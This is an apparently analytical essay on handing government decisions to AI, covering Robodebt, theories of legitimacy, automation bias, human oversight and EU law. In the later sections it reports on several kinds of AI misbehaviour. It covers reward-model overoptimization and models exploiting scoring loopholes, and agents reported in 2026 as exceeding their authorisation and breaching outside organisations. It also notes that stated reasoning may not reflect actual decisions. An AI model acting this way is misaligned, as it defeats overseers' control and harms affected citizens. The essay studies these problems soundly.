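Governments can do great harm with a bad measure and no advanced AI. From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme sought to recover supposed overpayments from people on welfare. A program compared the income they had reported to the benefits agency with their tax records. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the program often took their income for a longer period and divided it evenly across the fortnights.

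If someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, the program records A$1,000 for every fortnight. The yearly total of A$26,000 is correct, but every fortnightly figure is wrong.

This can create a debt that the person does not owe. Suppose, to simplify, that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. The person claims it only during the 13 fortnights without work and truthfully reports earning nothing, so A$600 is the right amount. At an income of A$1,000 a fortnight, the right amount would have been A$200. The program therefore calculates an overpayment of A$400 a fortnight, or A$5,200 in total.

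Income averaging gives the right answer for someone with the same pay all year. The policy expert Peter Whiteford explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that it is unlikely to be accurate for people without standard full-time hours. It is especially inaccurate for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

Before Robodebt, officials investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year. The new system could send 20,000 notices a week, and recipients had to prove they did not owe the money. A false match that might previously have wasted a few hours of an official's time could now put someone in debt.

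The Australian government introduced the robodebt scheme to save money, and by that measure it appeared to work for a while. By September 2019 it had cost A$606 million and recovered A$785 million. But the amount recovered counted all repayments, whether or not people owed the money. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against more than 400,000 people. Some people went without food or died by suicide as a result, according to AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*.

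The scheme lost far more money than it saved. AAP puts its total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That includes a settlement of A$548.5 million that the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026, on top of an earlier one in 2021. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* confirms that A$475 million of the new settlement is compensation.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, made 57 recommendations in 2023 and called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted by Prime Minister Anthony Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). In March 2026 Australia's anti-corruption commission found that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and cleared the other four (NACC, *Operation Myrtleford public statement video*). One of the two had intentionally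 misled officials in another department during work on a 2015 Cabinet submission (Information Age, *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout*).

Robodebt fits the omitted-attribute model better than Goodhart's law, because its savings target left out whether the debts were real, and averaging was a bad measure of irregular income from the start. A more advanced system might have recognised people with irregular work and left them alone. But if its designers had scored it on the money it recovered, it could have learned to look for people who would pay a false debt without arguing.

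### Would people do any better?

Supporters of delegation can reply that human institutions optimise bad measures too. People designed Robodebt, and Manheim (2020) argues in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that metrics are useful but some distortion is unavoidable whenever an organisation uses them. A government that rejects an AI system because its score is imperfect may leave the decision with a ministry whose target is just as imperfect.

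People rarely put all their effort into meeting a target. A nurse whose hospital counts patients seen per hour may still spend twenty minutes comforting someone who is frightened, even though this lowers the hospital's figures. A system trained only on those figures would learn to move on to the next patient. A fair comparison between people and AI systems would also count the harm that human discretion can do, such as when a nurse neglects patients she dislikes.

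Another reply is that an AI system could learn what people value instead of following a fixed formula. Language models already represent ordinary goals better than a formula does, which makes the crudest mistakes less likely. For example, a good model evaluating whether a heating policy had succeeded would probably detect that families with low bills were living in cold houses.

However, a system learns only an estimate of people's values, and training can exploit the mistakes in that estimate. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train a second model to produce answers that score well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains that if informative answers tend to be long, the reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores, and the second model will then write longer answers that are no better. The paper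 also describes it as plausible that future systems will become capable of actively manipulating the reward model, although those in its experiments were too weak to do this.

A system can understand a goal and still not pursue it. In the loophole study, models often refused when researchers directly asked them for loopholes, but almost never refused when asked to get a high score, even though their plans exploited the same kinds of gaps. Even if a system learned everyone's values perfectly, someone would still have to decide how to weigh them against each other.

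The most practical reply is that governments can revise the objective when it goes wrong. The second remedy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model depends on such revision, but people first have to notice the problem, and the score won't reveal problems with anything it leaves out. Complaints, surveys and independent inspections could reveal them, provided that somebody with the power to change the objective pays attention.

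Australia had such warnings. Whiteford says in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that he raised the problem with averaging in 2017, yet the scheme ran until late 2019. Technical difficulty didn't cause the delay, since the government only had to stop treating an average as proof of a debt. Revising an objective can therefore be slow even when the correction is simple, and it can be slower still when human reviewers approve a system's output without checking it.

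### What a stronger system changes

A more capable system doesn't always make a flawed measure more harmful. Suppose policies vary in quality with a standard deviation of 10 points, and luck adds variation of the same size to their test results. If a ministry tests ten policies and picks the one with the best result, that policy will on average score about 22 points above the average policy but be only about 11 points better. If an AI system tests 10,000, the winner will score about 54 points above average and be about 27 points better. The test then overstates the winner's quality by about 27 points instead of 11, but the ministry still gets a better policy.

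This is only true while the errors stay modest and the measure still tracks the goal. In the budget example, a weak system that can move only €20 million leaves the region with the best possible division of its money. A stronger system optimising the same score can move all €70 million, and it leaves elderly people without any home care. A measure can therefore become dangerous when the system is upgraded, even if nobody changes the measure.

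Results from weaker systems are a poor guide to when optimising the wrong measure will become harmful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warns that its findings may not hold once models can manipulate the measure. A government would have to repeat its tests after every major upgrade, because a score that was safe with the old system may not be safe with the new one.

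## Can a decision be legitimate if no person made it?

Suppose a government has solved the problem of measurement, and an AI system divides the national budget better than the finance ministry would. Its decisions would still close some hospitals and raise some people's taxes. A nurse who lost her job could accept that the system was competent and still ask what gave it the right to decide for her town.

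Political philosophers disagree about where legitimacy comes from. If it depends only on good results, an AI system could have it. But if it also depends on how people reach a decision together, a system that decides alone may lack legitimacy even when its results are good.

### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the theory most favourable to an AI ruler. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. He answers that people should obey an authority when obeying it helps them act on reasons they already have, a view he calls the service conception.

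Farmers who share a river in a drought all have good reason to leave enough water for the others, but none of them can tell how much that is. An AI system that monitors the river could give each farm a daily limit. *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority* (Cyr, 2019) applies Raz's three-part theory of authority to AI. Under this theory, the limits must rest on reasons that already apply to the farmers, such as the needs of people downstream, and not on the interests of the company that owns the system (the dependence thesis). They bind a farmer if she would act on those reasons better by following the limits than by using her own judgement (the normal justification thesis). Each limit also replaces her own calculation, so she shouldn't treat it as one more opinion to weigh (the pre-emption thesis).

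Some invented numbers show why the last part matters. The system's limit is right on 90 days out of 100. The farmer ignores it on the 20 days when it looks wrong to her, correcting a real mistake on 6 of them and making a new one on the other 14. She is therefore right on only 82 days (90 + 6 − 14) and would have done better to obey every time.

Raz's theory of authority does not require the authority to be human. He defends democracy mainly because it tends to produce sound decisions, so an AI system that reliably produced sounder ones seems to qualify as a legitimate authority.

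But the theory also sets conditions that would be hard to meet for a budget. Placani discusses one of them in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether the authority is legitimate. The farmers can do this by comparing the river with earlier droughts, but taxpayers can't see what a different national budget would have achieved. Raz also excludes matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. Choosing a spouse is one example, and setting a country's priorities may be another.

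Under this theory, a system can also have authority over some people and not others. If a farmer knows enough about rivers to work out a better limit herself, the system has no authority over her. But a budget has to bind everyone, including economists who could have written a better one. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification thesis fails to explain when a democratic authority is legitimate.

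### Why knowing better may not be enough

A retired traffic engineer may know better than the council where your street needs speed bumps. You would be wise to believe her, but she still has no right to install them. In Cyr's terms, a theoretical authority gives people reasons to believe something, and a practical authority gives them reasons to act. The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the assumption that theoretical authority brings practical authority.

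Danaher sets out the argument for rule by experts that Estlund wants to block:

1. Some outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure produces them, and people should judge political decisions by those outcomes.
2. Some people know better than others how to reach the good outcomes.
3. If so, decisions are more likely to be legitimate when those people have most or all of the authority.
4. Therefore decisions are more likely to be legitimate when power belongs to the experts.

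Estlund can accept the first two premises and reject the third. He thinks a government must also be able to justify its procedures with reasons that the people subject to them can understand and could not reasonably reject. Voters might all agree that an AI system forecasts well and still reasonably reject how it weighs heating bills against emissions.

The philosopher Thomas Christiano bases democratic authority on equality. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) summarises his view as requiring institutions to treat people as equals in a way those people can recognise. An AI system might spend €1,000 per resident in one town and €700 in another because it counted everyone equally and found that the second town needs less. But unless people in the second town can check this, they cannot tell whether they were treated equally or neglected.

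Sætra thinks equality could be an argument for AI technocracy. Rule by experts puts some citizens above others, whereas under an AI technocracy everyone would be free to debate society's values and no person would make policy. This is a good answer to people who object to rule by a privileged class, but a weaker one to Christiano, because citizens who are equally powerless do not have an equal say.

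Supporters of democracy can also base their objection on coercion. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, find this more promising than the complaint that experts would have illegitimate authority. They are discussing who should choose the values of AI systems in general, so they first have to ask whether those values can coerce users. There is little doubt that a tax coerces people, since those who refuse to pay face penalties. Their other questions still apply to a tax, including whether a democratic procedure can justify the coercion and whether rule by experts fails to.

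### Danaher's threat of algocracy

Danaher builds a similar argument about algorithms:

1. A legitimate procedure must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
3. Therefore this reliance threatens legitimacy.

He supports the first premise with the view that legitimacy depends on both results and procedures. If only results counted, a court could treat witnesses cruelly whenever this produced more accurate evidence, and a respectful process could justify a disastrous decision if only procedures counted.

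How much people need to understand is less clear. When a program selects people for tax audits, Danaher thinks they need to know more than that it looks for likely tax evaders. They must be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses, though they don't need to follow every calculation. That seems reasonable for someone who faces an audit. If the program penalises people for moving house often, for example, they could point out that seasonal workers have to move for their jobs.

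Volkov replies that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations to the public, and that algorithms do not seem to have those obligations in the way human rulers do. But the minister who put the algorithm in charge does have them. If she owes people reasons for cutting their benefits, she still owes them those reasons after she hands the decision to software. Albania's judges took a similar view when they held that officials cannot use technology to avoid responsibility.

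The second premise describes a tendency, and governments can resist parts of it. Danaher gives three reasons why algorithms are hard to understand: companies and agencies keep them secret, machine learning produces rules that nobody wrote, and programs build on other programs until no one can follow the whole. Governments could avoid the first problem by refusing to buy secret systems. Rost describes COMPAS, a fairly simple statistical tool that American courts use to estimate whether offenders will commit another crime. Its maker kept its workings a trade secret. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult it when sentencing, with warnings about its limits, but not to let it determine the sentence. The other two causes are harder to remove, and even a system that explains itself fluently may give a reason other than the one that produced its decision.

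Danaher does not conclude that governments should dismantle their algorithms, because these can catch tax evasion and may reduce some human bias. But he doubts the available remedies, such as giving every citizen an AI assistant that explains the government's AI. He compares this to chess teams made up of people and computers, in which the best human players could be a handicap because they questioned the computer too often. Citizens with assistants might likewise defer to two systems instead of one.

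### Would a human bureaucracy pass?

Few people could explain how a finance ministry decides what a particular hospital gets. If legitimacy required every citizen to understand every decision, existing governments would not be legitimate either. Sætra uses this point to defend AI, arguing that replacing one opaque institution with another that works better would leave people better off. Danaher answers that deference to experts is a compromise people should try to overcome, and that new technology could widen the gap between those who understand and those who don't.

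The first premise is more plausible if it applies to society as a whole. Most citizens never read the hospital budget, but an opposition party can hire an economist to scrutinize it, and a newspaper can print what she finds. Citizens still rely on experts, but these experts work for rivals who want to expose each other's mistakes. Many human bureaucracies pass this test, at least partly, and an AI system could too if outsiders could work out why it made its decisions.

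People inside a bureaucracy can also object. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) describes bureaucracies as places where officials with different judgements contest decisions, and argues that a liberal state depends on this internal resistance. If a minister secretly ordered lower benefits for districts that had voted against her, some officials might refuse, and one might tell a journalist. An AI system built to follow instructions might cut the payments without objecting. Human officials often fail to stop an unlawful scheme, as they did with Robodebt, but a government that replaces them with software has fewer people who could try.

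### Sætra's answers to five objections

Sætra assumes that AI makes better policy and asks whether any objection to using it remains. The first objection he considers goes back to Aristotle, who held that people fulfil their nature by governing themselves. Sætra replies that most people take little part in politics now, and that philosophers disagree about whether a political life is the best one. Both points are fair, but even someone who never votes loses the option to start if voting is abolished.

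The second objection is that people won't see a government as legitimate unless they take part in it. Sætra answers that they would take part by choosing society's values. He adds that Thomas Hobbes thought a government could be legitimate because it kept people safe. But as with the carbon price, choosing values gives people little control unless they also choose how much weight each value gets.

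Third, some people think computers should never make decisions that affect human wellbeing. Sætra points out that this would rule out even the software that helps a car brake, and adds that a machine that cannot be moral cannot be immoral either. These points defeat the broadest form of the objection, but not the narrower claim that people should make the decisions that sacrifice one group's interests for another's. Braking software rarely has to make such decisions, but anyone who sets a public budget makes many of them.

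Sætra says people can judge a system by its results without understanding how it works, just as politicians rely on economists whose methods they can't follow. He also argues that a system is transparent if nobody hides anything about it. But if a government published every number inside the system, a family whose clinic had closed would still learn nothing useful. Good results don't show that a decision was legitimate either. Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues that showing a decision was justified leaves open whether the right body made it and whether it followed a proper procedure.

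The last objection is that nobody would be accountable. Sætra suggests holding the system's makers legally responsible or creating a human council to supervise it. A company can pay for damage caused by a faulty product, but a voter can't sue over a decision to fund roads when she would have preferred schools. The council is the better idea because it could answer for the goals it set and for keeping the system switched on, though not for the details of a budget it couldn't explain.

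Sætra concludes that none of the five objections defeats an AI technocracy, as long as people keep control of its goals and can scale it back. According to the University of Oslo, he also suggests that people who value democracy may need to develop new and stronger defences of it.

### When nobody can follow the reasons

Future systems might rely on reasoning that no human could follow. Rost argues that theories of legitimacy rest on an unstated assumption that rulers and ruled think in roughly comparable ways. He separates opacity, where people lack the tools to see how a system reasons, from incomprehensibility, where they could see all of the reasoning and still not follow it. A patient reader can understand a difficult 200-page opinion by a judge, but patience won't make a system understandable if its advantage comes from thoughts no human can have. Limiting such a system to reasons people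 understand could remove that advantage.

Rost thinks Raz's theory gives such a system its best chance of legitimacy, since people would need to judge only its record. But they would have to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and a much more capable system could influence the figures they used. The usual checks might also fail together. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question its leaders and replace them. When a system is far more capable than its overseers, explanation, questioning and punishment all become weaker, because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge what the system has done.

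The argument concerns a hypothetical superintelligence that outperforms every human institution at most tasks of government. Even for such a system, the argument would apply to some decisions more than others, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Even if nobody understood how a system found a new school bus timetable, parents could easily see that every child arrived on time and that the city needed three fewer buses. People can't check a decision to spend less on home care and more on universities in the same way, so they need to know the reasons for it, or at least how the system weighed the two.

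### A right to a human decision

Some lawyers would give each person a right to have a human make decisions about them. A 1995 European Union directive gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with some exceptions. Danaher doubts that human review solves the problem, because even if a few experts can understand the system, citizens will have to depend on those experts.

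In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American legal scholar Aziz Huq considered several possible grounds for such a right, including accuracy and people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons. He found that none justified it in general, and instead proposed a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court.

His conclusion makes sense for many individual cases. If human officials wrongly refuse disability benefits to 12 in every 100 applicants and a machine wrongly refuses 5, a right to a human decision could easily make applicants worse off. They would benefit more from a right to a decision by a properly tested machine.

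A right to a well-calibrated decision is harder to apply to a national budget. A forecast is well calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, but there is no equivalent test of whether defence deserves 8% of public spending. A budget also affects millions of people, and their complaint is less that a machine judged their individual cases than that citizens no longer decide together, which a right claimed by one person at a time can't restore.

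### Acceptance and the will of the people

Legitimacy differs from alignment, which concerns what a system pursues. Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a legitimacy crisis, because people also ask what gives someone the right to set its objectives. He compares this to social media, which made it far easier to speak in public, yet users still questioned why a few companies should make the rules.

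Abiri uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense, meaning that people believe a power is rightful. He recommends earning that belief by having institutions people already recognise make the rules and give reasons in familiar terms, and by letting people get decisions reviewed. For the budget, parliament could adopt the weights after a public debate. A hospital that lost funding could receive a plain letter explaining why and appeal to an impartial reviewer.

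These steps would help, but believing that an AI ruler is legitimate does not make it so, because a government could persuade people to accept one by lying about the AI's record. Stone and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Legitimate power, illegitimate automation*, criticise theorists who confuse legitimacy with public acceptance, or with accuracy, fairness or efficiency. The survey results are therefore evidence about whether people would accept AI government, and only indirectly about whether it would have a right to rule.

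In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue that no single collective will exists for a machine to discover, because the answer depends on how someone chooses to measure it. This challenges the idea that an AI system might make legitimate decisions by finding out what the people want and doing it. They think tools that combine many people's opinions into one statement can reveal common ground, but warn against making the results binding.

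Suppose 60 people live in a city and 40 in the countryside. A new city hospital has the support of 55 city residents and 5 rural ones, or 60 in total. Repairing existing clinics has the support of 33 city residents and 22 rural ones, or 55 in total. A program that ranks proposals by total support will list the hospital as what the people want. One that ranks them by agreement between groups, as some of these tools do, will list the clinics, which have 55% support in both groups.

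Elections also depend on the method of counting, and their results bind people. One difference is that voters know in advance that they are making a decision and what their ballots will do. Someone who tells a chatbot that her local clinic is shabby hasn't voted to close a hospital. Revel and Pénigaud compare these summaries to a compass, which can help a group choose its route but doesn't choose the route for them.

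### Voters who change their minds

A referendum seems to give an AI system permission to govern, but that permission can outlast public support. In a hypothetical country, 58% of voters agree to let an AI system divide the budget every year. Over the next three years it closes 40 small hospitals and spends the savings on ambulances and preventive care. Fewer people die, but residents of many towns miss their hospitals, and people dislike having nobody to argue with. By the third year 65% want to end the arrangement, but it continues because the law requires a two-thirds majority to end it.

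The vote matters little under the normal justification thesis. The system keeps its authority if it still helps people act on their reasons better than they would without it, and the fall in deaths suggests that it does. The voters' regret might show that the system has overlooked something, such as the fear of living an hour from a doctor. But if it has counted everything properly, regret alone would not end its authority. Raz could avoid this result by treating the budget as a matter that people should decide for themselves, even if they would decide less well.

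On Estlund's view, the referendum gives the system more legitimacy than expertise could, because voters can authorise it without agreeing that it is wise. Stone and Mittelstadt also think democratic authorisation is a more promising basis for automated decisions than consent, which the 42% who voted no never gave. But by the same reasoning, it is strange that 65% cannot take back the power over everyone that 58% gave the system.

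Christiano's argument gives a further reason. The voters had an equal say in the referendum, but they used it to limit the say of later voters. If people vote for about sixty years on average, around a sixth of the electorate will be new after a decade and will never have had a chance to refuse. Rost's model of a limited AI authority includes regular reauthorisation, which would give them that chance. Reauthorisation would work only if voters could judge how the system had done and still had a workable alternative.

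The system might analyse millions of messages and report that voters are mistaken about what they want, because they value longer lives above nearby hospitals and so "really" support it. Under Revel and Pénigaud's rule, this finding could inform the next campaign but could not overturn the vote. Otherwise the system's own interpretation of public opinion would determine whether the public could dismiss it.

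Sætra's defence leads to the same conclusion, because he makes the ability to scale back AI a condition of using it. Under the two-thirds rule, that condition fails whenever a clear majority wants to leave but can't. A country could still protect itself against a passing mood, for example by requiring two simple-majority votes six months apart, which would delay the decision without letting a minority block it forever.

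Withdrawal would not make the system's earlier decisions illegitimate. Taxpayers couldn't demand refunds just because the majority had changed its mind, any more than they can when a government loses an election. The 40 hospitals would still be closed, and reopening them would require money from the next budget.

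## Can people delegate a decision and keep control of it?

A vote can end an AI system's authority but can't correct its individual decisions. Most governments promise closer control, in which an official can correct or stop each decision the system makes. This is attractive because it seems to combine a machine's speed with a person's judgement. Albania's judges insisted on human oversight, and the UAE built its control tower to help provide it. Such oversight works only if the official can recognise a bad decision and is able to correct or stop it.

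### What a supervisor needs

Suppose a benefits agency lets an AI system refuse applications and asks an official to review every refusal. She needs enough time to read the file, information about why the system refused, the competence to have decided the case herself, and the authority to overrule the system without harming her career. Having three doesn't make up for lacking the fourth. An expert with full authority and a clear explanation will still miss mistakes if she has two minutes for a file that takes an hour to read.

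Reviewers often have little time even before AI is introduced. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied debt cases in Los Angeles in which a company can win because the person it sued never responded. Court lawyers spend about four minutes on each case, and a typical file has 55 pages. They have to check more than a dozen legal requirements, which leaves less than 20 seconds for each. The researchers audited 188 cases that the court had granted and found that the court should have rejected 4% outright and reduced the amount owed in 10%.

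### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time, but the experiment shows that expertise reduces automation bias without removing it.

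*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found smaller effects. Its participants gave their own answer before they saw any advice from an AI system. Members of the general public then switched to follow incorrect advice 9.0% of the time, and participants at West Point, the US military academy, did so 3.9% of the time. The two experiments used different tasks, so they aren't directly comparable, but committing to an answer first may have made people harder to mislead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI system's mistakes when each correction took extra work.

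A reviewer can also make a good system worse. Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 200 wrong. The reviewer catches 60% of its mistakes but also overturns 5% of its correct decisions, so she fixes 120 cases and spoils 40. The agency then buys a better system that gets only 50 wrong. If the reviewer works as before, she fixes 30 cases and spoils about 48. Review improves accuracy only if

*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

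where *e* is the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, *c* is the share of those mistakes that the reviewer catches, and *f* is the share of correct decisions that she wrongly overturns. As the system improves, the reviewer has to become more careful about overruling it. The agency may still want her to review refusals if wrongly refusing someone does much more harm than wrongly paying them.

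Worledge and colleagues had 66 law students review debt cases, with recommendations from a language model in half the reviews. They also tested the AI system alone on the same cases. Each recommendation cited the passages it relied on, with links to the original pages. Across seven legal requirements, unaided students were right about 88% of the time on average, the AI system 93% and students with the AI system 94%. Students using the AI system were also about a quarter faster. They sometimes accepted bad advice on questions that unaided students got right, but they caught most of the AI system's mistakes.

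The assisted students' small lead over the AI system alone could be due to chance. The students also had up to ten minutes for each case, while court staff usually spend four. But the study shows that people can supervise an AI system usefully when checking an answer is much quicker than finding it. A person can easily check a date of last payment once someone has pointed to the page, but can't confirm in the same way that a carbon price should be €90.

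### Green's case against relying on supervisors

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". Green argues that most of the evidence shows people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. An agency can avoid the restrictions on solely automated decisions by having someone approve whatever the computer produces. Discretion doesn't reliably help either, since American judges who overrule risk scores often do so to detain people whose scores favoured release, and they tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

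Green's second objection is that oversight policies make people comfortable with bad systems. In the Wisconsin case about COMPAS, the court relied on judges' freedom to disregard the risk score, and it upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one anyway. Green points out that this is contradictory, because the score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use it if it never does.

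A supervisor is also convenient to blame. After Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the chief of police blamed the investigators. The investigators had done a poor job, but the chief's department had chosen the system, and he himself had said that it was wrong 96% of the time.

Green would move the main safeguard from the individual supervisor to the institution. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing and show evidence that the proposed supervision works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the system only after democratic approval. Before the first real refusal, the benefits agency would therefore have to test its reviewers on files that contain known mistakes. If the reviewers missed most of the mistakes,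 the agency would have to change the arrangement or abandon it.

This is a better safeguard than simply requiring a supervisor by law, though Green is a little too pessimistic about supervisors. He says that research might find ways to improve their work, such as having people make a preliminary decision before they see the machine's. The Los Angeles study supports him, because the tool's designers built it around checking. But the evidence on both sides has a weakness. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues that most empirical research on oversight consists of controlled studies of artificial tasks, which reveal little about what supervisors do at work.

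### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning program to score childcare benefit claims by their risk of error or fraud. The program counted not being a Dutch citizen as a sign of risk. Officials examined the highest-scoring claims by hand, but they could not see why a claim had scored high, so they had no way to judge whether suspicion of the family was reasonable.

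The authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, many of them on low incomes or from immigrant families. It often demanded the whole benefit back over a small mistake, such as a missing signature, and many families fell deep into debt. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Liberties, a civil-liberties group, still cites it in debates about European data law.

The program was only part of the cause. Officials and judges had for years read the law as requiring full repayment, and investigators also targeted families without the program's help. The software in Robodebt miscalculated what people owed, while this program helped choose whom to suspect, and the harsh repayment rule caused much of the harm. Explaining the program's scores would have helped officials notice the discrimination, but a family could still have had to repay everything because of a missing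 signature.

### Supervising agents

A person reviewing a risk score checks one number, but an AI agent produces a long series of plans and actions, often faster than anyone can read them. Suppose an agent takes 40 steps to renew a trade licence and handles 5,000 licences a week. If a person spent 30 seconds approving each step, the agency would need about 42 full-time employees for approvals alone (200,000 approvals ÷ 120 an hour ÷ 40 hours).

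*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them. Users who face constant requests for permission stop reading them (approval fatigue). They also lose skills they no longer practise. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating supervisors, training them to notice fatigue, and slowing agents down at important points. Much of their evidence comes from programmers and office workers rather than governments, but a ministry whose staff never calculate a benefit by hand would face the same problem.

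Supervisors can instead look at the system's overall performance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this being "over the loop", where people set the objectives and review the totals. This saves time but hides individual mistakes. If the agent wrongly refuses one licence in 500, the weekly report will show 99.8% accuracy while ten shopkeepers a week risk having to close.

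People also have to be able to rely on an agent to stay within its authority. In 2026 some developers reported that their AI agents had gone beyond what they had authorised. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, and OpenAI published a technical report in August on an incident in which its agents had attacked another company. These incidents show that instructing an agent to stay within a boundary may not be enough to keep it there. They happened during tests of security skills, so they aren't evidence of how often an agent would exceed its authority while renewing licences.

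Public power depends on legal limits. If a tax official freezes a bank account without legal authority, a court can cancel the order and the official may lose her job. An AI agent that did the same could freeze thousands of accounts before a judge saw the first complaint. Governments should therefore limit an agent's technical access to what it has legal authority to do. For example, an agent authorized only to check tax returns should not have login credentials that also let it freeze bank accounts.

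Governments are still working out how to delegate decisions to AI and keep control of them. Officials in an OECD working group wrote in September 2026 that the capabilities of agentic AI are developing faster than the arrangements needed to keep it safe. Aldane (2026) reports in *Estonia set to be first country to create digital identities for AI agents* that Estonia plans to use these identities to track agents' decisions. They would help investigators find out which agent acted, but an agent that has one could still exceed its authority.

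### Lessons from administrative law

Caputo's comparison of AI systems with government agencies suggests some further controls. His paper, which he calls preliminary, is about using AI to govern AI, so applying his argument to taxes or carbon prices goes further than he does.

American law first limits when Congress may delegate. Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle", and it must be extremely explicit when it hands over power on questions of major importance. Both rules would work for AI, because they constrain the legislature and don't depend on how the machine reasons. A law that told a ministry to "use AI to improve climate policy" would not be enough to let software set a carbon price. But an intelligible principle can be quite vague. American courts have accepted "the public interest", for example. Human officials fill the gaps with a shared sense of what the legislature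 wanted. A legislature that delegated to an AI system would need to say much more, including the value of *w*.

Congress also faces limits on what it may delegate. A delegation should serve a specific purpose and not be a general grant of power. Caputo suggests that people should keep making some choices about AI, or at least closely direct them, such as how much risk is too much and how the military may use autonomous systems. A country could make a similar list for other subjects, perhaps starting with who may vote and when to go to war.

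When agencies use their power to make rules, they must announce a proposed rule and consider comments from the people it would affect, who often know things the agency doesn't. This "notice and comment" procedure suits a carbon price that changes once a year. An hourly price would change too often for people to comment each time, but the government could still invite comments on the objective and the limits on the price.

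The duty to give reasons is harder to transfer. A court that suspects an agency of inventing its reasons after a decision can compare them with the record of what officials considered at the time. An AI system can produce a record too, but Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what led to its actions.

One advantage of AI is that people can test it for bias by having it decide the same case again with a different name on the file, whereas a judge would remember the case. Worledge and colleagues changed the defendants' names in 155 debt cases to ones that suggested a different race or gender, and found that the system's accuracy differed by less than two percentage points. Such tests find only the biases that someone thinks to look for, but they work even if the system's explanations of its decisions are false.

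Finally, courts review whether an agency considered the evidence and explained its choice, which American lawyers call "hard look" review. In 2024 the Supreme Court stopped requiring judges to defer to agencies' interpretations of the laws that give them power. A sensible equivalent for AI is that a system should never have the final say on how far its own authority extends.

### What the law requires now

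In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) keeps the 1995 directive's protection against significant decisions made solely by a machine, with several exceptions. Regulators have tried to close the loophole that Green describes. The British data regulator, for instance, says a decision still counts as solely automated if a person rubber-stamps it.

The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft of the member states' compromise left the change out, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, but The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reported that the European Parliament had not yet adopted its own. The existing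 Article 22 applies until the two agree on a final law.

The EU's AI Act is more specific about supervision. It requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, and the people responsible must be able to interpret the system's output, watch for signs of trouble, guard against automation bias and override or stop the system. These are good requirements, but lawmakers have postponed them. For AI used in areas such as education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, the National Law Review reports that the start date has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the requirements now start on 2 August 2028.

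Both laws mainly protect individuals from decisions about them. A carbon price changes everyone's heating bill but isn't a decision about any one person, so Article 22 would probably not apply. Setting national policy also does not fit easily into the AI Act's high-risk categories. The stronger legal limits on delegating such a decision are constitutional, such as the rule that the EU legislature may delegate only "non-essential elements" of a law.

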